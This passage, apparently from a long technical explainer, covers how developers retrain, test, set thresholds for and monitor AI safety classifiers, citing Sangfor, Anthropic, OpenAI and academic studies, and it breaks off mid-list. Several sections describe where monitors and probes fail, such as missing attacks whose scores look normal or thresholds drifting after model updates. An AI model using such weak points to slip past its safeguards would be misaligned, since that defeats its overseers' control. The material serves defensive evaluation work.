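The researchers also tested the final version on recreations of three published attacks that resemble the three attack styles in the table. Its F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain no benign cases, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100. F1 also overstates recall when every case is harmful. The three scores correspond to recall of about 89%, 94% and 86%, so the classifier still missed about one in seven examples of the third attack.

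A round takes about 16 hours, or about 24 with the repair stage. Of the 16 hours, staff work takes about 2, generation 5, checking and rebalancing 3, and training on eight H100 graphics processors 6. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. These are all elapsed times, so they can be compared directly, but they exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat and the review before release.

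SESG closed 14 of 15 threats over two months between April and June 2026, or about seven a month. Staff had previously closed three or four a month. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so both attempts failed and staff took over.

All of this evidence comes from one company, and its own researchers chose the six threats they describe in detail. They repeated the six rounds with three other base models of up to 8 billion parameters and got similar results, but they used the same tests. SESG handles only single requests or single-turn exchanges, because most of Sangfor's traffic has that form. It may not work for attacks spread over a long conversation or for AI agents.

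### Keeping what the classifier already knows

A neural network that trains only on new data can lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) further trained three open safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless, general instruction-following examples. One classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards.

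The effect was large, but the test had only 20 prompts. The new data also taught the model to follow instructions instead of classifying them. Its answers afterwards were neither refusals nor harmful help, so it may simply have stopped giving verdicts. A retraining round with properly labelled exchanges should do much less damage. Hossain and colleagues restored refusals to 75% by penalising changes to the internal features that separate harmful from benign prompts.

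**Starting point.** In Sangfor's overview, each round seems to start from the deployed classifier, but in the detailed description, training starts again from the base model. Starting from the base takes more computing, but nothing from a failed round carries over. If the developer later discovers that a batch had bad labels, they can remove it and retrain, whereas a classifier that continues from the last version keeps whatever it learned from that batch. Ming and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches, so their results can't show how much starting from the base helps.

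Replay, the alternative to training on all past data, mixes a stored sample of old examples with the new ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) lists replay as one of three common remedies for forgetting. The others are penalising changes to what the network has learned and adding new parameters for each new task.

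Sangfor keeps all of its retained examples, which is practical with a small classifier. Each round adds roughly 2,000 to 2,800 examples to an initial 200,000. At seven threats a month, the data would take about a year to double. A larger classifier might need to switch sooner to replaying only a sample of the old examples, and the developer should then sample each threat separately. If 300 of 200,000 examples concern one rare harm, a random 5% sample would contain only about 15 of them.

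**Full or partial updates.** Sangfor retrains every parameter. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to update quickly after deployment, trains only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, and leaves the original ones unchanged. Its classifier, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, measures how far a prompt lies from the average safe and unsafe training prompt, and a large distance triggers an update.

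Yang and colleagues tested this on ten known attack styles. The classifier usually reached its best detection rate after only two updates. They also checked how well it still labelled ordinary prompts, and compared adapters with full training:

| Update method | Average share of new attacks caught | Median F1 on ordinary prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adapter | 99% | 0.85 |
| All parameters | 100% | 0.80 |

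Full training may have scored 0.80 because it taught the classifier to flag everything. The updates contained only attacks, and the ordinary test set had 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. If F1 treats unsafe as the positive class, flagging every prompt would score 0.80 and catch every attack. Including benign examples in the updates, as Sangfor does, might have prevented this without an adapter, so the result may not show that adapters protect earlier skills. Hossain and colleagues also used adapters, and their classifier still lost its ability to refuse.

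In a further test, the researchers updated one AdaptiveGuard classifier on all ten attacks in turn. The classifier caught 100% of each attack, but they measured this right after training it on that attack. They didn't retest the first attack after the tenth, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier had forgotten it.

The automatic trigger is a bigger weakness. In the test, all of the attacks and none of the ordinary prompts were unfamiliar in form. In real traffic, most unusual prompts are probably harmless. The reported precision of 96.8% implies that about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts (3.5%) triggered an update. At that rate, a million mostly benign exchanges would produce about 35,000 false triggers.

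When Sangfor's researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on their own six threats, it marked none of the false territorial claims or dangerous safety advice as unfamiliar, because they looked like normal text. For the other four threats, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples. The researchers gave it the full batch anyway, and it still scored below SESG, although it sometimes finished sooner. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in scores to adapters alone.

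### Changing the policy without retraining

A developer using a model that reads the policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can respond to some failures by editing the policy instead of retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach when harms are new, fast-changing or subtle, or when a developer has too few examples to train on. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy for Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks.

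This flexibility takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters, almost 70 times as many as Sangfor's classifier. But it uses only 5.1 billion of them at a time and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single H100.

Writing out the reasoning also takes time. *RealGuard* (2026) compares two safety classifiers, each with 8 billion parameters. The one that wrote out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds per decision, and the one that reasoned internally took 57. The faster one also scored slightly higher at judging requests, with an F1 of 82.8 against 81.0.

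OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) states that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy in an internal test that applied several policies to each text at once. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%. These figures look low because a text counts as wrong if the model makes a mistake on any one policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, which requires simpler judgments, the larger model's F1 was 82.9.

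Complicated policies cause more trouble. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed its rules in invented concepts so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The table gives the share of conversations for which the list was exactly right:

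| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

A blocking system doesn't need the exact list of broken rules, because one is enough to stop an answer. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% suggests that a developer can't keep adding exceptions to a policy and expect gpt-oss-safeguard to follow them. Asking about one rule at a time helps a lot, but the second policy then takes about 29 checks per conversation, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions apply to which rule.

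### CoPE and the cost of reading a policy

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, that also takes a policy as input along with the text. It outputs a single token in under 200 milliseconds. Chakrabarti and Willner have a financial interest in the results because they founded Zentropi, which sells content classification based on this model.

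CoPE was trained on policies that contradict one another. The same insult might be a violation under a strict policy and acceptable under a lenient one. Since the correct label changes with the policy, the model can't succeed by memorising which texts usually count as harmful.

This only works if each policy gives clear answers. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then labelled the same texts under both versions. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, and the researchers revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Any developer could use this test to find vague rules before giving a policy to reviewers.

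| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public test set | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the two were level on the one public test set in the table. The internal tests used new versions of policies on topics CoPE had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a policy on a new topic, such as cyberattacks. All the tests were in English.

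In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Zentropi's co-founder Willner (2026) reports taking about an hour to build a classifier for a new harm, requests to undress real people. It did well on examples from the social network X, but he had not tried it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. Sangfor's 16 hours is much longer, but it includes generating data and training.

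A classifier with an editable policy can be about as accurate as a fine-tuned one. *Jev-Guard* (2026), which tests a classifier that reads its policy as an editable tree of rules, reports 93.72% accuracy on 7,033 records, compared with 93.36% for a model fine-tuned for the task. That difference is not statistically significant. A full review took about 240 milliseconds. But performance varied a lot by task. When the system looked for security flaws in software, its accuracy was 96.9% on single functions and 50.0% on pairs of functions.

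### When retraining is still necessary

Editing a policy helps when the classifier interprets the content correctly but has the wrong rule. Sangfor could probably have covered false territorial claims by adding a sentence or two to its policy. A policy edit could not have fixed the mathematical attack, because the policy already prohibited the underlying requests and the classifier had to learn to recognise them.

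Retraining may also be necessary in a two-stage system such as OpenAI's. If the fast first classifier misses a new attack, the attack never reaches the policy-reading model, so changing that model's policy won't help.

A dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks. It also costs less to run on every exchange, so a developer with heavy traffic may want to retrain even after a policy edit has solved the immediate problem.

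A developer can use both methods for the same threat. They can edit the policy on the first day, have the policy-reading model suggest labels for suspicious traffic, and train the fast classifier once reviewers have checked enough of those labels. The edited policy needs the same tests as a new classifier, because an exception written for one kind of request can change the decision on others.

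## Testing a new version before release

Retraining usually fixes the failure that prompted it. Before releasing the new version, the developer also has to find out whether it has become worse at catching other attacks, and how many harmless exchanges it will block. This takes several test sets:

| Test set | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of known attack types | Recall on familiar attacks | Too easy if the training data contains close relatives |
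| Attack types absent from training | Whether detection carries over to new methods | Covers only the methods someone chose to hold out |
| Earlier failures, kept as regression tests | Whether an old weakness has returned | No evidence about new attacks |
| Near-boundary benign exchanges | Wrong flags where they are most likely | No estimate of the rate in ordinary use |
| Random sample of real traffic | The share of ordinary use that the classifier flags | Almost no harmful exchanges |

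The attacks used to test the classifier should work against a model without safeguards. Otherwise the classifier gets credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic removed prompts that didn't get harmful answers from a helpful-only model.

The same paper recommends regression tests because a new version can do better overall while becoming much worse against one type of attack. Sangfor's deployment rule includes a check of this kind. Regression tests need new labels when the policy changes. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. If an old test case for searching source code is still labeled "block", a correct decision by the classifier will count as a failure.

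Testing on a random sample of traffic can miss that a classifier is a serious nuisance to some users. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary Claude.ai traffic. On 1,000 real chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. Claude Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that they cut the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

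### When test examples resemble the training data

Suppose a developer writes five variants of each known attack and puts a random fifth of all the examples in the test set. About 99.8% of test examples will then have at least one other variant of the same attack in the training set. Because of this overlap, called leakage, the classifier can score well by recognising those variants, and the developer will learn little about how it handles attacks it has not seen.

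In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of leakage using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. He trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The AUROC was 0.997 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, but 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on one dataset and by only 1 on another, so a developer can't correct for leakage by subtracting a standard amount.

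Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could do well by learning which dataset an example came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies during training, and none solved the problem. Holding out whole datasets for testing measures performance more accurately but doesn't improve the classifier.

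The developer can keep all variants of one attack together, in either the training set or the test set. The two sets can still overlap if one tester invented several attacks, because people reuse their favourite methods. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by building a test set only from testers whose work had never been used in training, so it measures whether a classifier can handle attacks from new people. Some overlap can remain, since two testers may have learned the same trick from the same website.

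The researchers also used this test set to choose how much weight to give each classifier in a combined score. This is another form of leakage, because they picked the weights that did best on those particular attacks. For the combination of a probe and a small classifier, equal weights would have done almost as well, so the effect was probably small. But a developer who adjusts dozens of settings this way could inflate the result much more.

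An attack can be new in its method, its subject or both. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which tests how well detectors catch attempts to extract confidential text from AI systems, separates these cases with four test sets: one with familiar content and attack templates, one with only new content, one with only new templates, and one with both. If a weapons classifier did badly only on new methods, generating examples on more subjects would be the wrong remedy.

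Developers can also search for leakage after they have built the training and test sets. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for AI agents, used embeddings to find the most similar training example for each test example. For at least 99.7% of the test instructions, the closest match had a similarity below 0.90. Some of the software tools in the tests resembled tools in the training data, but when the researchers removed those training examples and retrained, performance didn't fall systematically. Removing similar examples and retraining is worth copying, because similarity alone doesn't show whether the overlap affected the score.

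Outside developers usually can't check a public classifier's training data, so if it scores poorly on new tests they write, they can't be sure why. Young (2025) tested ten public safety classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that training on the published prompts may explain the difference. But the new prompts may also have been harder, because they disguised harmful requests as research or business tasks.

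*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall for a detector made by ProtectAI, from an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen examples from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as a failure to generalise to newer attacks. However, Fomin found that the same company's detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests in his tests, because it is designed to detect prompt injection. The JailbreakBench examples include 100 harmful requests, so the detector may have scored zero mostly because the test didn't match its task.

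### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold by fixing a limit on the false-positive rate and then maximising recall within it. With one classifier, the developer chooses the lowest threshold that stays within the limit, because lowering the threshold never reduces the number of attacks caught. If the limit is 0.1% and the developer has 10,000 benign conversations, the classifier can flag ten of them, so the developer sets the threshold at the 11th-highest score and flags only conversations that score above it.

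Separate input and output classifiers have a threshold each, and many pairs of thresholds can meet the same limit. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic searched for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system within three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, false positives could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with the unguarded model;
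- on single-turn WildChat prompts, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful, false positives could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues used a single, stricter limit of 0.1% refusals on WildChat. In their two-stage system, the limit applied to the second stage, which controls refusals. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

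A classifier that meets a single limit may still flag some kinds of benign traffic much more often than others. At the same threshold, one of Fomin's probes flagged 0.4% of a set of general questions and instructions but 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless science questions than the other classifiers, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Anthropic's earlier limit on OR-Bench would have given some protection against this.

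The developer should choose the threshold on one set of examples and report results on another. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents connected to business software, chose its threshold on a validation set and froze it before the final test. It used the threshold with the highest F1, but F1 depends on how common attacks are in the validation set. If attacks are much rarer in real traffic, the chosen threshold will probably be too low.

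Many studies don't report results at a usable threshold. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences for AI systems that look up documents and found 12 with no reported false-positive rate at the threshold they would use in practice. An AUROC can't substitute for that rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no company would choose.

### How little a small sample proves

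The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai corresponds to about 19 conversations out of 5,000. If Anthropic ran both systems on the same answers, the classifiers could only add refusals, so they added all 19. The rate in other traffic is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%. At a million conversations a day, that would be about 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals daily.

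The threshold in the earlier example is even less certain because it is based on ten flagged conversations. The true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 1,000 benign conversations instead of 10,000, a limit of 0.1% would allow only one flag, and the threshold would depend on the two highest-scoring conversations in the sample.

A classifier that catches every attack in a test may still miss others. Suppose it catches all 300 attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n attacks with no misses is about 3/n.

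The attacks in a test set are rarely independent. If the 300 examples are ten variants each of 30 attacks, and the classifier treats all variants of an attack alike, the test has only 30 independent examples, and the upper limit is about 10%.

Even a true miss rate of 1% gives little protection against a determined attacker. The rate applies to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test, but attackers keep trying until something works, then use it again. Once someone finds a method in the missed 1%, their success rate may be close to 100%. A developer therefore needs people to attack the new version itself, in addition to testing it on a fixed collection of attacks on earlier versions.

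Comparing two versions on the same examples makes better use of a small sample. Suppose the old version catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and the new one catches 915. Young compares classifiers with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where exactly one of them is right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Here b is the number of attacks that only the new version catches, and c is the number that only the old one catches. If b is 20 and c is 5, the new version has a net gain of 15 attacks and χ² is 9, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If b is 95 and c is 80, the net gain is still 15, but χ² is about 1.3 and the gain could easily be due to chance. The second result would also be a warning, because the new version misses 80 attacks that the old one caught.

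### A month of shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Shadow deployment tests a classifier on real users' topics, languages and odd phrasings, and lets the developer look for problems without blocking anyone.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper gives it as a share of all queries. This is a flag rate. With the symbols used earlier, where π is the share of traffic that is harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

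flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F.

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million exchanges. If 100 of the million are harmful and the classifier catches 90, the other 410 flags are wrong and the false-positive rate is 0.041%. If 400 are harmful and it catches 360, only 140 flags are wrong and the rate is 0.014%. Unless someone labels the flagged exchanges, the developer can't tell these cases apart. The flag rate is still a useful upper limit on the false-positive rate, as long as the classifier flags harmful exchanges more often than benign ones.

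A change in the flag rate is hard to interpret. The rate may rise because the new version makes more mistakes, because it catches more harm, or because more people attempted misuse that month. Running the old and new versions on the same traffic rules out the last explanation. Reviewers can then read the exchanges on which the versions disagree. If each version flags 500 exchanges and 400 of these are the same, reviewers need to read only 200 to find out which version makes better decisions.

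Shadow deployment is a poor way to measure recall, since almost no misses would turn up in a random sample. It also can't show how people will react to being blocked. And if the old classifier is still cutting off answers during the trial, the new one can't be tested on the text that would have followed.

### Anthropic's four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared the separate input and output classifiers, the exchange classifier and two versions of the two-stage system. The final version used a probe as its first stage, which costs almost nothing to run because it reuses the main model's own calculations. The table gives computing cost relative to the first system:

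| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Red-team attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final, with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

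The compute saving is large enough to be convincing. The refusal rates are harder to compare, because the final system's figure comes from the shadow deployment, while the others come from the first week after each system went live. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, which compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point rise from 2025, but that rise came from a classifier with a different policy, thresholds and traffic. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, the drop is about 32%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

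The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the first system and one in the last, which received 22% of the two systems' combined attempts. If the two were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be in the last system. A single vulnerability there is compatible with a true rate from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, a range that includes the rates of all three other systems.

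Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat each attempt as independent. In the final test, people made about 114 attempts per hour of estimated work. Many of these attempts must have been small changes to the same idea, so the number of different attacks was far below 198,000. One unusually skilled tester could also have changed any of the smaller counts.

The conditions also changed between tests. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 had little effect, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight target questions and made the changes to rewards and guidance described earlier. Better-prepared testers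 may have made the newer systems look weaker than they were, so the table could understate the improvement.

A fairer comparison would assign testers at random to the old or new system, with the same main model, questions and rewards. It would also need to be much larger than the four tests, which together had about 1.7 million attempts. If the old system had 0.019 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts and the new one had half as many, testers would need to make roughly 2.4 million attempts against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

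## Detecting and handling drift in live traffic

A classifier can pass every release test and still get worse after deployment because the traffic or the correct labels change. The table gives an example of each kind of drift that affects safety classifiers.

| What changes | Example | Can the developer detect it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|
| How common harm is | A scam spreads online, and ten times as many users ask for help with fraud | Partly, since more exchanges get high scores |
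| The form of the traffic | A chatbot gains users who mix two languages in one sentence | Often, since scores or embeddings change |
| What the policy counts as harmful | The policy starts to forbid answers that give lethal doses of pesticides | No, since the texts and scores stay the same |
| The guarded model | A company replaces the model whose internal activations its classifier reads | Mostly, by rescoring old labelled examples |

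Correct labels can change even when the developer hasn't edited the policy. Anthropic's rule on software vulnerabilities, for example, depends on what other companies' models can find. A developer couldn't detect this kind of label change from the exchanges or their scores.

Drift signals that don't need labels are as ambiguous as a change in the flag rate, so someone still has to read a sample of the exchanges. Grouping unfamiliar exchanges, as Sangfor does, helps them choose which to read.

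### Correcting for a changed base rate

The easiest kind of drift to correct is a change in how common harm is, provided that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same as before. If a classifier's scores behave like probabilities, a score of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). When the share of harmful traffic changes from π₀ to π₁, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

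If the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio of the new odds of harm to the old is about 10.1. An exchange with a score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 4.3, or a probability of 81%. The developer can estimate the new share, π₁, from the flag rate with the same correction used for Pinterest's prevalence figures, as long as recall and the false-positive rate haven't changed.

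This correction can't adapt the classifier to a changed policy. Suppose the policy newly forbids pesticide doses, and the old classifier gives such answers a score of 0.02. If they make up 0.1% of traffic and other harm makes up another 0.1%, the harmful share has doubled to 0.2%. The correction then roughly doubles the odds, which raises the score to 0.04, still far too low to flag. Raising it to 0.5 would take a factor of 49, which would also raise every harmless exchange with a score of 0.05 to 0.72. The correction multiplies all odds by the same number, so it never changes how exchanges rank, and the new policy requires pesticide answers to rank above those harmless exchanges.

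*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations on a program that sorts requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. The program acts on a request only when it is confident enough, and its precision is the share of the requests it acts on that it sorts correctly. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old examples to match the new mix brought precision back to 93.5%, but the program then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

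The researchers then kept the requests the same and turned some of the program's confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help, because the mix of requests had not changed. With a 5% change, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the program acted on only about half of the requests. With a 10% change, even new labels were not enough to confirm that the program met its precision target, so it stopped acting altogether.

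### Comparing recent scores with old ones

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) monitor looks for changes in the classifier's scores. It keeps a reference set of scores from a normal period and compares it with the most recent scores, perhaps the last 100. For every possible score x, it calculates what share of each set is at or below x. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|, over all x.

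If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 75% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on traffic without drift and chooses a value that D rarely exceeds.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on four safety classifiers. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and did not raise one on a matching stream with no switch, which Leong calls "control-validated" detection. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the other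 13.2% failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes.

Detection speed depended on the combination of classifier and type of change. The monitor needed about 28 prompts to detect paraphrased requests with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, and 86 with Google's ShieldGemma. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that is fast with one classifier will be as fast with another.

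These streams changed much more abruptly than real traffic does, from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in a single step. In a simulation with a steady mixture, the KS monitor detected the new prompts at least 80% of the time only when they made up 20% of traffic. If one exchange in 10,000 is normally harmful, a hundredfold increase would bring the harmful share to only 1%. Methods that add up small deviations over time detected a 4% mixture after about 930 prompts. However, Leong's two tests of one such method on varied harmless traffic gave conflicting results. In one, it raised false alarms on every stream, and in the other, false alarms hardly increased.

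An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. Even a perfect classifier would set off the monitor's alarm, because it would give the harmful prompts high scores. In one of the five kinds of change, Leong's software shortened the texts so much that 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text, and the monitor still detected the switch.

The monitor can also miss a real change in traffic. Leong ran it on 22 attacks that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. Their scores looked like those of ordinary harmless traffic, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. With only 22 attacks, this is weak evidence about how often such failures occur, but any monitor that reads only scores can't detect a harmful exchange whose score looks normal.

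When Leong set the threshold on one source of prompts and then added harmless general conversations, code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, so the false-alarm rate might have been even higher on unfiltered traffic.

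Even a 2.6% false alarm rate could be too high. If it applied to each window of 500 exchanges, a service with a million exchanges a day would get about 52 false alarms daily. A busy service would need a stricter threshold or much longer windows, and either would delay real alarms.

### When the guarded model changes

Some classifiers read the guarded model's internal activations, as the probe in Anthropic's two-stage system does. Updating the model can change the activations that the same text produces, and the probe may misread them.

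Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a small change is enough to destroy such a classifier. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They did not then update the models. In their main simulation, they added random noise ε to each embedding z and rescaled the result to a length of 1:

z′ = (z + ε) / |z + ε|.

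With noise of 0.028 per coordinate, AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, which is chance level. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The noise can push comments well past the classifier's decision boundary, so many wrong answers have confidence as high as right ones. A developer who watched only average confidence could easily underestimate the damage.

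The noise was much larger than the paper suggests, however. The paper describes noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about 1 degree. But the noise is added to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. For an embedding of length 1, that is a turn of about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues also caution that real updates may cause different changes.

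Real updates do less damage to a probe's ability to rank exchanges. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested the probes after various model updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 0.70 in 13.75%. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes for harmful requests degraded somewhat less.

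Duan repaired the probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learns a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but under a lenient standard that counted a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70.

A classifier's AUROC can stay high after its threshold has stopped working. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but far more exchanges can exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in public releases of models such as Llama and Mistral. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it unchanged afterwards. In 18 comparisons,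 AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case.

In another comparison, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but its recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users wouldn't complain about being blocked less often, so the developer might not notice that the probe was missing far more harm.

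The developer can fix this by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, with no new labels. A mapping like Duan's was not enough by itself. With one common way of fitting it, the false-positive rate was still too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case, so a developer who uses a mapping should reset the threshold afterwards.

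The developer also needs to rescore stored harmful examples after each update, because harmless prompts can't show how much harm the probe still catches. The old labels remain valid for this as long as the policy has not changed.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Score monitors detect unusual traffic, but a developer mainly wants to know when the classifier is wrong. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026), Sandoval and Topcu proposed using the classifier's activations to estimate when it is wrong. A classifier built from a language model may still represent features that matter to a new policy, even if training taught it to ignore them when deciding.

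The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small probes. One estimates the chance that an exchange the classifier passed was harmful, and the other estimates the chance that an exchange it blocked was harmless. If either estimate exceeds 50%, the system reverses the decision. Two probes matched the policy better than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons, probably because missed harms and wrong blocks have different features.

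Sandoval and Topcu had GPT-5-Nano label the examples according to a written policy. They tested three public classifiers on two datasets, and agreement with GPT-5-Nano's labels rose in all six combinations. For Llama Guard 3, for example, it rose from 86.4% to 92.6% on one dataset. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful exchanges that the classifiers had missed. In three combinations, they also blocked more harmless exchanges, with the largest rise from 1.8% to 8.8%.

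Agreement with human labels rose in only four of the six combinations. The worst result was for WildGuard, an open classifier whose agreement on one dataset fell from 98.7% to 95.7% after correction. GPT-5-Nano itself agreed with the human labels on only 93.0% of that dataset, so the probes had moved WildGuard towards a judge that differed more from the human reviewers.

**Repairing the probes.** The same error estimates act as a drift monitor. The system counts the decisions that the probes consider doubtful and raises an alarm when the count stays above its usual level. The developer then follows these steps:

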